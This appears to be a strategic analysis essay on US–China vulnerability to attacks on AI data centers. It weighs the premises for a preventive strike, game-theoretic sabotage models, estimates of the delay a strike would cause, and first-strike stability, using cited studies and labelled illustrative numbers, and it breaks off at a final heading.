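Analysts who seem to disagree about which country is more vulnerable are often making different comparisons. In the Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars write that both countries' home data centers have some protection compared with sites abroad. Delaney calls current compute easy to sabotage compared with a future system of underground or widely dispersed sites. In the Maryland and Sandia model, two competing nations have the same ways to degrade each other's resources, so the model is useful for tracing the effects of an attack but cannot show which country is more exposed.

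Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. The researchers traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others, and modeled the effects of a crisis over Taiwan and of an economic split between the two powers. The estimate therefore covers chips throughout the economy, including those in cars and appliances. The comparison could be different for AI compute, because the United States has most of the world's AI chips and, as Stanford HAI notes, one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the leading ones.

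In a conventional missile war limited to the two homelands, China would be more exposed, because the United States has many more ways to reach it. In a covert campaign of physical sabotage, the United States is probably more exposed, although nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much compute saboteurs could disable. Overseas sites don't clearly favor either side. China is closer to American data centers in Southeast Asia, but it rents more than a third of its own compute abroad, and Washington could cut off part of that without attacking.

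China is more exposed as long as chip supply chains keep working, because it would take longer to replace lost chips. Rebuilding Ulanqab with the same type of chip would take about 160,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, a quarter of all that China had acquired, by ChinaTalk's count. Colossus 2 has twelve times as much compute as Ulanqab, but Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If each company devoted its entire output to the task, Nvidia could replace Colossus 2 in less than half the time Huawei would need to replace Ulanqab.

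Other shortages could still slow American reconstruction. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors report that large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, that some take up to five, and that many of their critical parts come from China. The American advantage in chips also depends on factories in Taiwan, well within range of Chinese missiles. If a war stopped production there, the United States would keep its much larger stock of chips but lose most of its ability to replace them.

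## Why a less exposed power might strike

A state whose own AI compute is hard to reach could attack a rival's data centers and expect to lose less if the rival hit back at its own. That is not enough to make a strike worthwhile. The full argument for one has five premises:

1. The rival's AI is a serious threat.
2. A strike would set it back.
3. Retaliation in kind would hurt the attacker less than the strike hurt the rival.
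4. Waiting would be worse.
5. The wider costs of war would be bearable.

Only the third premise concerns the exposure gap, and a state with a large advantage there would still have no good reason to strike if one of the others failed. Karl Mueller of RAND, who also led the *Striking First* study, writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives some leader a motive to attack and deterrence also fails. The first, second and fourth premises supply the motive, while the third and fifth are about whether deterrence holds.

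### How threatening a rival's AI would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human performance on a wide range of tasks. Mueller writes that its advocates think it could give a state military and cyber power that no rival can withstand, defenses that can stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate other countries' politics. A rival with all four could dictate terms to any other state.

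James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, doubts that AI could make a nuclear-armed country helpless. An attacker would have to destroy the country's whole arsenal at once or stop nearly every warhead it launched. Destroying the arsenal would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody could test together beforehand. Decoys would make this harder. Even if the attacker had a near-perfect missile shield, the country could deliver a bomb in other ways, such as smuggling it in or sending it into a port on an underwater drone. Fearon points to North Korea, which has about 7% of the American population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons.

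This is a good answer to the fear of conquest, but it doesn't rule out lesser threats. Fearon accepts that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An American president might consider that a serious threat, though it would justify much less risk than a threat to national survival.

The economic and political gains are uncertain too. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. A state with AGI would need to find valuable tasks it could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases this might not work.

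But leaders may believe otherwise, and Mueller thinks their beliefs matter more for deterrence than how close AGI really is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely. According to findings quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive war is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think that change will be rapid and that the first to reach AGI will stay ahead. The newsletter describes this as a dilemma, because experts who convince a government that AI will be extremely powerful may also give it a reason to attack.

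### Strike and full retaliation

The second premise depends on how many sites the attacker can hit and how fast the rival can rebuild. China's three largest known AI data centers hold about 13% of the compute inside the country, so destroying them would cause far smaller losses than those in the example below.

This example tests the third premise with invented numbers. State A has 40 units of compute and state B has 60. A strikes, B retaliates in full against A's compute, and each side loses the share of its compute that the other can reach. If A loses 30% and B loses 80%, A is left with 28 units and B with 12. A's share of their combined compute rises from 40% to 70%. If both lose 80%, A is left with 8 units and B with 12, and A's share stays at 40%.

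In general, the exchange multiplies the ratio of A's compute to B's by

(1 − share A loses) ÷ (1 − share B loses).

In the first case this is 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5. A gains ground only if it loses a smaller share of its compute than B does, regardless of which had more at the start. But the starting positions affect how much A gains.

| Starting position | Compute before (A, B) | Share lost (A, B) | Compute after (A, B) | A's share of the two |
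|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trails | 40, 60 | 30%, 80% | 28, 12 | 40% → 70% |
| A trails, equal exposure | 40, 60 | 80%, 80% | 8, 12 | 40% → 40% |
| A leads | 60, 40 | 30%, 80% | 42, 8 | 60% → 84% |
| A leads by a wide margin | 75, 14 | 30%, 80% | 52.5, 2.8 | 84% → 95% |
| A trails by a wide margin | 14, 75 | 30%, 80% | 9.8, 15 | 16% → 40% |

The last two rows use the estimated American and Chinese shares of world compute in 2025, but the losses are still invented.

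A can improve its position relative to B and still end up with less compute. In the first row it loses 12 of its 40 units, so its companies, laboratories and armed forces have less to work with. The exchange leaves A better off only if it cares more about its lead over B than about its own output. Countries that stay out of the fight also gain in relative terms. A third power with 20 units would double its share of the three countries' compute, from 17% to 33%. A's advantage would shrink as B rebuilt, unless A kept attacking.

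A bigger problem for A is that B doesn't have to aim at compute. After losing most of its data centers, B could attack A's air bases, ports or power stations, or A's allies, and A's well-protected data centers would do nothing to prevent it. A's low exposure protects it only against retaliation in kind, which B has little reason to choose precisely because A's compute is hard to reach. (The example also assumes that B retaliates at full strength. A would do better if its first strike weakened B's response.)

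So A should strike only if it values the improvement in its position more than everything it would lose in the war, including losses not shown in the table.

### Leading and trailing

A less exposed state that already leads in AI has relatively little to gain from striking. Based on the 2025 shares, even if a strike led China to lose 80% of its compute and the United States to lose 30%, the American share of the two countries' total would rise by only about 11 percentage points. Mueller notes that a state with AGI might still attack to preserve its advantage. But a leader can also try to stay ahead without going to war, by building more data centers and refusing to sell chips to its rival. Its best reason to strike would be evidence that the rival was about to overtake it despite having less compute.

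A less exposed state that trails its rival has a stronger motive to strike, because it might end up dominated and may fall further behind each month it waits. But it also has to destroy more of its rival's compute to catch up. In the last row of the table, A remains behind even after destroying 80% of its rival's compute. If A lost 30% of its own, it would have to destroy about 87% of its rival's to draw level.

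Trailing states could instead let the leader do the expensive work and then copy it. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower", content for the United States to reach AGI first because it expects to put the technology to better use. In that case it would want to spy on American laboratories rather than sabotage them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

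The fourth premise therefore depends largely on how bad it is to come second. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster, riskier one. The country that develops AGI first gets a positive payoff. The other gets a different payoff, which is also positive because it can adopt the technology later. Both countries are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste.

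The same comparison applies to a preventive strike, although the model doesn't include one. The most a trailing state could gain from a strike is the difference between the payoffs for coming first and second, so striking makes sense only if it would lose less than that by doing so. The model also assumes that only one country ever develops AGI. If the second country can build its own a few months later, it loses less by waiting, and the case for war is weaker.

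### American planning for a Chinese lead

The most prominent recent discussion of striking data centers concerns a scenario in which the United States trails in AI. The United States is also the less exposed side in a conventional missile war.

CNAS published Stokes's report in August 2026. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, assumes rather than predicts that AGI is imminent or already exists, and follows the choices facing Washington and Beijing through four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is close, one has it, and both have it.

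*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report on what a "laggard state" might do. Such a state could infiltrate the leader's AGI systems or attack them over computer networks, and Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". It could also resort to bombing, which Stokes calls the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French technology site Developpez.com.

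The CNAS report's formal recommendations are more cautious than much of the coverage implied. It advises the government to hold an exercise exploring the circumstances in which Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project and the means it might use. An AI-generated notice in an incident database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, presented this as a proposal for strikes. The report also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China develops it first.

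In early September, Stokes went into more detail at an online event. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify military strikes on Chinese data centers, according to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026) in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, whose headline calls the idea extremely reckless. The article also quotes the arms analyst William Hartung, who objected to attacking data centers over how China might or might not use them in the future.

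Hartung's objection raises a problem with timing. Before China has AGI, the evidence that it poses a grave threat will be weak. Once China has it, a strike may come too late, and China may be able to use the new system in its response. CNAS concedes that the four phases could be hard to tell apart if nobody can clearly observe AGI's arrival, which would make a strike even harder to time. Two of the options also conflict, because bombing a data center could destroy the systems that American spies hoped to copy and would certainly put China on guard against spying.

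An exercise could still be useful. Officials would have to name the sites, the weapons and the evidence, and they might find that no combination was good enough. But Beijing might hear about the planning and conclude that Washington had already decided to strike.

### What a war would cost

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend when both sides have nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the larger and stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. The side losing on the battlefield can raise the risk of nuclear war or use a few nuclear weapons. The result depends on which side will accept more risk, so an advantage in compute, or in protecting it, doesn't decide the outcome.

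A small chance of nuclear war can outweigh a large gain. Suppose A's leaders think nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad as a rise in their share of compute from 40% to 70% would be good. They should reject a strike that adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, even if the strike is certain to succeed and has no other downside.

If A strikes because it believes AI will decide which country dominates the other, B may well share that belief, and would then accept more risk to protect or avenge its data centers. If B thinks AI matters less, it may respond more mildly, but then A may have misjudged the threat. A strike looks most attractive to leaders who believe that AI is decisive and that their rival doesn't realize it. The second belief is hard to justify if the rival is spending heavily on AI.

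Much of Fearon's argument concerns invasion, so it applies less to a state that bombs a few remote data centers without trying to conquer anyone. American leaders could reasonably doubt that China would risk its cities over those data centers, and that doubt might tempt them to strike. But they would have to be very confident that China wouldn't retaliate, since a mistake could be catastrophic.

A country would have less to lose from a strike if it were already at war with its rival, because it would already be suffering many of the losses of war, although escalation could add to them. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Neither aim would require the attacker to believe in AGI. A large exposure gap probably matters more during a war than in peacetime, because the attacker is deciding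 which targets to hit rather than whether to start a war.

Covert sabotage also carries less risk for the attacker. Mueller observes that deterrence by denial works poorly against attackers that risk little, because they have no strong reason to hold back even if they will probably fail. Some cyberattacks on AI projects would carry little risk, and a victim that can't prove who was responsible will find it hard to threaten punishment. The fifth premise is therefore much easier to satisfy on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, though the likely damage is also smaller. The state with the advantage may also be a different one, since the United States is probably more exposed than China to physical sabotage.

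### Sabotage as an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine how the United States and China might behave on the way to AGI. In its first model, the two countries play a prisoner's dilemma once. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Both therefore choose sabotage. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone.

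The following payoffs are invented, but they have the same structure. Each country starts with 3 points, gains 1 if it sabotages the other, and loses 3 if the other sabotages it. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B refrains | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sabotage earns A an extra point whether B refrains (4 instead of 3) or also sabotages (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both sabotage and end up with 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each if both had refrained.

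Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by punishing betrayal. One possible explanation is that a wonder weapon could end the contest before betrayal could be punished.

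Unequal exposure changes the basic game. Suppose B's sabotage lowers A's payoff by only 0.5 points, while A's sabotage still lowers B's by 3. If both sabotage, A gets 3.5 and B gets 1. A now prefers mutual sabotage to mutual restraint, which would give it 3. B can't persuade A to stop by offering to stop too. It would have to offer something else or threaten something other than A's compute.

These results depend heavily on the payoffs. If the risk of war lowered the saboteur's payoff by more than 1 point, each country would do better to refrain from sabotage, whatever the other did. The equilibrium is therefore more plausible for hidden cyberattacks than for missile strikes, but this kind of game can't be used to estimate how likely either is.

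In the last version of Root's model, both countries also face dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to other actors, and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These shared dangers could create the conditions for cooperation to stop the technology from spreading. In the unequal example, A would come to prefer mutual restraint if the dangers of continued sabotage lowered its payoff by more than half a point. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. On these payoffs, the less exposed country would be harder to persuade to accept mutual restraint.

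## How much delay a strike on compute would buy

Even a state that escaped retaliation would gain little from destroying its rival's data centers if the rival recovered within months. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a 2026 LessWrong post that summarizes a longer paper, gives the most detailed estimate of the delay. It uses simulated attacks on American and Chinese compute to estimate that such attacks would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. Delaney mentored the project, and both Khoja, who defends MAIM, and Abecassis, who criticizes it, gave feedback. According to a note on the post, its views predate and do not represent those of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

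### How the model works

The model uses effective compute to measure progress, which counts both hardware and software. If a better algorithm trains an equally good system with half the arithmetic, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The author expects hardware to contribute at most about a thousandfold increase by 2030, so any growth beyond that must come from software.

The first step in estimating the delay is to set a target, either the effective compute needed for a superhuman AI researcher or the amount needed for superintelligence. Both milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach them.

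The second step is to forecast how much compute each country will have. The forecast uses a projection by the researcher Romeo Dean for the growth of world compute, and Epoch AI's datasets for how that compute is divided among countries and sites. Data on Chinese clusters are sparse, so it uses ChinaTalk's estimates, which put China's share at about 14%, and lowers the figure to 9% by the date of the strike. The reduction assumes that by then the United States will have partly closed off China's legal imports, smuggling and rented foreign compute. If US controls fail to do this, China will reach each target sooner than the model predicts.

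An attack on hardware also slows software progress, because developers use chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. The last step is to remove the destroyed compute from the forecast and calculate how much later the country reaches the target. Each result gives the delay from destroying a certain percentage of national compute, regardless of how many attacks that would take.

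### What each kind of attack achieves

The simplest attack is a single strike that destroys between 50% and 90% of a country's installed compute. In the model, even a 90% loss causes very little delay, because on current trends each year adds more compute than the year before.

An invented example shows why the loss fades. A country starts with 100 units of compute, and its stock would normally double every year. Each attack removes 90% of its target, and the example leaves out software.

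| Attack | Right after | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Installed compute, once | 10 | 110 | 310 | 710 |
| Chip supply only | 100 | 110 | 130 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Both, plus new compute as it arrives | 10 | 11 | 13 | 17 |

After a single attack on installed compute, the country returns to 100 units in about 11 months and reaches 800 units only about two months later than it would have without the attack.

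Attacking chip supply causes a longer delay because most of the compute a country will have in a few years doesn't exist yet. In the strike model, the longest delay from attacking supply is nearly ten times the longest delay from destroying installed compute once. The author assumes that losing the leading chip factories would remove more than 90% of future production for years, even if the firms that supply their machines and memory were unharmed.

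But an attack on chip supply leaves existing chips running. In the example, it would not stop a project that needed only 100 units. By the time AI systems are visibly powerful, their developers will already have installed most of the chips they need, so an attack on supply is most effective early, when there is the least evidence to justify it. A government that waits for better evidence has to attack the data centers instead.

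Attacking a country's installed chips and its supply of new ones at the same time doesn't greatly increase the longest possible delay, but the attack remains useful until later in AI development. A country that has lost most of its installed chips depends on new ones, so cutting off the supply hurts it more.

In the most severe scenario, the attacker follows the initial attack by destroying 90% of the compute that comes online each month. Damaged factories produce few chips, and most of those are soon destroyed. A comment under the post *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, apparently by the strike model's author, estimates the delay from an attack of about this severity. Cutting the leading developer's present and future compute by 90% and attacking chip supply would delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years if done early, but by only about six months if done just before the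 developer would have finished.

Five years is therefore not a firm upper limit. For a government that wants to wait for clear evidence, the more important limit is three years, because no scenario produced a longer delay when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. The sustained scenario is also hardly a strike in the usual sense, because the attacker would have to keep bombing a nuclear power's territory month after month.

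### Pooling the surviving compute

A government whose data centers have been bombed could take over the surviving ones and give them to its leading AI project. In the model, the leading company receives 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of everything built later, and uses it all for AI research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from a one-time attack on both installed compute and chip supply.

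Suppose, for illustration, that the leading company has 25 of a country's 100 units of compute. The author assumes that a leading company uses 37% of its compute to serve customers, which leaves 15.75 units for research. An attack then destroys 80% of the compute at every company. Of the 20 units that survive, the government gives the leading company 18, which is more than it had for research before the attack. If the attack destroyed 90%, the company would get 9 units, so its research compute would fall by 43%.

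An attack on chip supply alone could even help the project it was meant to stop. In the same example, the company would rise from 15.75 research units to 90. The post calls such attacks "involuntary industrial policy" and warns that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could have this effect on the United States.

The model probably understates how hard it would be to pool the surviving chips. They would differ in type, be spread across many sites, and run different companies' software. A large training run might not fit at any surviving site, and taking the chips from their current users would hurt the businesses that depend on them.

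A country that pools its compute before an attack will have less left to pool afterwards. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that China will centralize its compute in clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. The United States, where several competing companies own most of the compute, would have more left to pool after an attack. But the fears that might lead a rival to strike could also lead Washington to pool its compute first, in which case American development would already be faster when the attack came.

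### If rebuilding is slower

This analysis assumes that the defender keeps racing despite the attack and spends whatever it takes to keep construction on schedule. Private investors and insurers might refuse to finance or insure buildings that an enemy has shown it will bomb. The government could take over the financing, but it would have to do so while also paying for a war. If construction in the earlier example fell to half its planned rate, the country would have 360 units three years after a single attack on installed compute, instead of 710.

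Even with enough money, a defender could not simply order extra chips to replace those it lost. A CNAS report on chip supply (2026) finds that chip production already limits how fast companies can add compute, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The defender would have to wait for chips already planned, and the strike might have destroyed some of the buildings and power connections meant for them.

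Growth may slow even without an attack. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. On current trends a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would push that to about 2035. Slower growth would lengthen recovery from a strike. If the country in the example increased its stock by 50% a year rather than doubling it, it would need about 19 months instead of 11 to get back to 100 units.

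The simulated attacks destroy only hardware, leaving researchers, algorithms and saved copies of the weights intact. This is reasonable for the weights, which developers can copy to many places, and for what engineers have already learned. But a real war could kill or scatter staff, cut off foreign talent and divert electricity to other uses. Omitting these effects mostly makes the estimated delay too short. However, a frightened government might also give AI research far more people and money than before, which would make the estimate too long.

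The three-year limit also depends on the assumption that AI systems will soon speed up AI research. Better algorithms would then arrive so quickly that the defender could do without much of the lost hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress after AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It estimates a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one, but acknowledges that guesswork and subjective judgment significantly influence its results. If software progress doesn't accelerate, the defender will need the lost hardware for longer, and a strike will cause a longer delay than the model suggests.

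These forecasts can also change substantially. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project revised its model and pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, partly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. That shift was about as large as most of the delays in the strike model.

### Other estimates

*How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* estimates that a company that lost 90% of the compute it uses for AI research and development would progress about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Compute stays constant both after the cut and in the comparison case without a cut, so the result is closer to the effect of a sustained attack than of a single strike.

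The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls by less than compute does. There is a partly offsetting effect. A company with less hardware needs better software to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is harder to find. If research effort falls by a factor of r, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, the slowdown is

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)).

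For example, if r = 4 and β = 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. With the same r, N would be 4 if improvements never got harder (β = 0) and would approach 10 if they got harder extremely quickly.

Late attacks cause less delay because a slowdown multiplies the time remaining. If a strike slows a project by a factor of N, the delay is (N − 1) × the time the project still needed. With a sixfold slowdown, a project one year from its goal loses five years, while a project one month away loses five months. The five-month delay is close to the six months in the strike model's late case. The five-year delay is well above that model's three-year limit, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because compute keeps growing in only one of the baselines.

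Part of the difference may also come from how each model treats past training. The AI Futures Project's model multiplies all the training compute a developer has ever used by the current efficiency of its software. Treating a 90% cut in compute as a 90% loss of that total overstates the slowdown, because the developer still has its best AI model. Leaving the total intact understates the slowdown, because the calculation then applies new algorithms to training that finished years earlier. The sixfold estimate avoids this by applying each algorithm only to later training. The strike model borrows the AI Futures Project's treatment of software, and if it also multiplies all past compute by current efficiency, its estimated delays could be too long or too short.

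Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a much rougher estimate, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth about one to two years. By that rule, a country that lost 90% of its compute would fall about one to two years behind where it would have been, though the gap would shrink as new chips arrived. That delay is near the bottom of the strike model's range.

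The strike model and the sixfold estimate are not independent, because both build on the AI Futures Project's work. The sixfold estimate also relies partly on a poll of AI researchers for how much software progress depends on compute. Both results put the delay from a late attack at months to a few years. This agreement is useful, but it is weaker support than separate lines of evidence would be.

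### Why the same delay would cost China more

In the comment's example, an early and severe attack would delay either the United States or China by about 7.5 years. In this model, the two countries therefore differ mainly in how hard it is to inflict that damage.

The author thinks a strike would have to hit at least several dozen targets to cause a delay of several years, which would be enormously difficult for the United States and "almost infeasible" for China. China would have to destroy considerably more targets than the United States would, with armed forces much less able to fight far from home. This is a military judgment, not a result of the simulation, but it is consistent with the two countries' very different access to bases near each other.

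China would also damage its own AI industry by attacking the chip supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, and China buys other American-designed chips legally. Destroying the factories that make them would leave fewer to buy or smuggle. If the United States then struck back in proportion, China would probably end up further behind than before.

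China has the stronger motive to strike because it is the trailing power, but it is less able to act on that motive, since it would need a very large attack to gain more than a short delay. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* points out that a small strike would make full American retaliation harder to justify, since Beijing could call the strike limited and offer to negotiate, or use insiders instead of missiles. But the model suggests that destroying a handful of sites would not delay the U.S. long enough to be worth it.

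If China moved ahead, as in the CNAS scenario, an American strike late in China's development would delay it by at most three years under this model, and perhaps by much less if China had time to pool its surviving compute.

### Delay and denial

MAIM relies on denial, but these results suggest that an attack on compute would only delay a determined rival, and MIRI considers delay a weak deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that deterrence could slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently. It predicts that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites will eventually make large data centers unnecessary, leaving an attacker without obvious targets.

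MIRI's essay on MAIM reports similar results from two tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he calls this a limited sample. He adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips of different types, under different operators, might be even harder to disable with one piece of malware.

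The paper that presents the strike model doesn't reject AI deterrence altogether. Cyberattacks or economic sanctions might discourage a state from automating its AI research, at less risk than missiles. But nobody knows how much delay either would cause, and a cyberattack often works only once because the victim finds the flaw and fixes it.

A delay can still be valuable if governments use it to make AI safer or to negotiate. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone might value three years highly. But an attack makes the time harder to use well. The victim has new reasons to race, to move its projects into protected sites and to put them under military control, and it will be less willing to let the attacker inspect them. If it wins the race anyway, it will have little reason to treat the attacker generously.

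A negotiated halt could last much longer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that a global moratorium on making AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing compute or algorithmic research. A country that kept to such an agreement would not be trying to rebuild, as the victim of an attack would. But the proposal rests on the possibility that the world has not yet built enough hardware for dangerous AI, so a moratorium would achieve less the longer governments waited, as would an attack on chip supply.

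## Why a more exposed power might strike first

The state whose data centers are easier to hit may attack first if it becomes convinced that an attack is coming, even though it would seem to have the most to lose from a fight over data centers. It may also attack when it sees no attack coming, because it expects its rival's weapons to become more dangerous over the next few years.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

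In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how fear of an attack can cause one. He imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, so either man may fire in self-defense.

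Schelling asked whether two rational sides' fears of attack would feed on each other. In his simplest model, they don't build up in a gradual spiral. Each player gets 1 point if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, −0.5 if only the other attacks, and 0 if both do. Each also has a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps because of an accident or an irrational leader, and both players know these chances. Attacking becomes the better choice once the other side's chance of attacking passes 50%. If both chances are 20%, neither player chooses to attack, and each one's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If one player's chance is 80%, the other chooses to attack, so the first does too.

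Fear can spiral when it makes mistakes more likely. Schelling's example is a warning system that may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. A government that fears an attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and may lower its own standard of evidence.

AI infrastructure could produce many false alarms, since a failed cooling pump or a stalled training run can look like sabotage. Governments might have little time to investigate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about the arrival of AGI in which participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. That response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which are slow partly because they give officials a chance to catch errors.

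The political scientist Robert Powell was less worried about first-strike advantages. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), he studied games that remain completely stable even though striking first leaves a state better off than striking second. He concluded that such advantages are only one of several interacting factors that determine whether a crisis is stable.

### Data centers are not bombers

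Schelling thought the danger of surprise attack came from the vulnerability of weapons rather than of people. A first strike is tempting if it can destroy the other side's ability to strike back. He pointed out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

In this respect, a data center is more like a city than a bomber base, because the weapons that could retaliate for its loss are somewhere else. In the earlier example of full retaliation, A had 40 units of compute and lost 30%, while the more exposed B had 60 and lost 80%. B is left with 30% of the surviving compute whichever side strikes first. Striking first therefore saves B no compute, and it starts a war that might never have happened.

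AI would be more destabilizing if it threatened nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. That fear depends little on how many data centers the state might lose.

### If a first strike weakens retaliation

B has a reason to strike early if its first strike would reduce A's ability to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a first strike by either side halves the other's retaliation.

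- If B strikes first, A loses 30% of its compute and keeps 28 units. A's weakened response destroys 40% of B's compute instead of 80%, leaving 36 units. B has 56% of the surviving compute.
- If A strikes first, B loses 80% and keeps 12 units. B's weakened response destroys 15% of A's compute instead of 30%, leaving 34 units. B has 26%.
- In peace, B has 60%.

B's best choice depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. Let p be the chance that A will attack if B waits, and let C be everything a war would cost B apart from its share of compute, such as deaths, ruined industry and the risk of escalation. C is measured in share points. If C is 20, B's leaders would give up 20 percentage points of the two countries' compute to avoid those other costs. B prefers to strike first if

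p > (3.75 + C) ÷ (33.9 + C).

The 3.75 is the share B gives up by striking first instead of staying at peace (60 − 56.25). The 33.9 is the share it loses if A strikes first (60 − 26.1). C appears twice because B incurs it in either war. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) applies a ratio of the same form to nuclear war and calls the threshold the "critical risk".

The threshold is about 44% if C is 20 and 77% if C is 100. It also depends on how much capacity to retaliate survives a first strike.

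| Retaliation left after a first strike | B's share if B strikes first | B's share if A strikes first | Threshold if C = 20 | Threshold if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 46% | 28% | 65% | 86% |
| 50% | 56% | 26% | 44% | 77% |
| 25% | 63% | 24% | 30% | 71% |

In the last row, B gains share even compared with peace, so only the other costs of war give it a reason to wait.

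For nuclear powers, C could be far above 100. Suppose B's leaders, like A's in the earlier example, consider nuclear war 1,000 times as bad as a 30-point rise in share is good. A 1% chance that a strike would lead to nuclear war then adds 300 points to C. That alone raises the threshold to 91% when half of the retaliation survives. The threshold would be even higher if B's allies would desert it for starting the war.

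By the same calculation, if half of the retaliation survives, an unprovoked strike raises A's share by about 34 points, from 40% to 74%. If the harm from war equals only 20 points for A, A should attack even when it is sure B won't. B's 44% threshold then hardly matters, because B should expect an attack anyway. If the harm equals 100 points for each side, neither wants to attack unprovoked, but A's threshold is 69%, lower than B's 77%. Both sides gain about 30 points by going first rather than second, but B gives up a better position by ending the peace. In this example, the less exposed side therefore needs less evidence before it strikes.

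An exposed state that trails in AI is slightly less inclined to strike first. If B has 40 units and A has 60, with everything else unchanged, B's threshold at C = 100 rises from 77% to 82%. This case is closer to China's position in a missile war with the United States, except that China has few conventional weapons that could reach American data centers.

### What would make moving first matter

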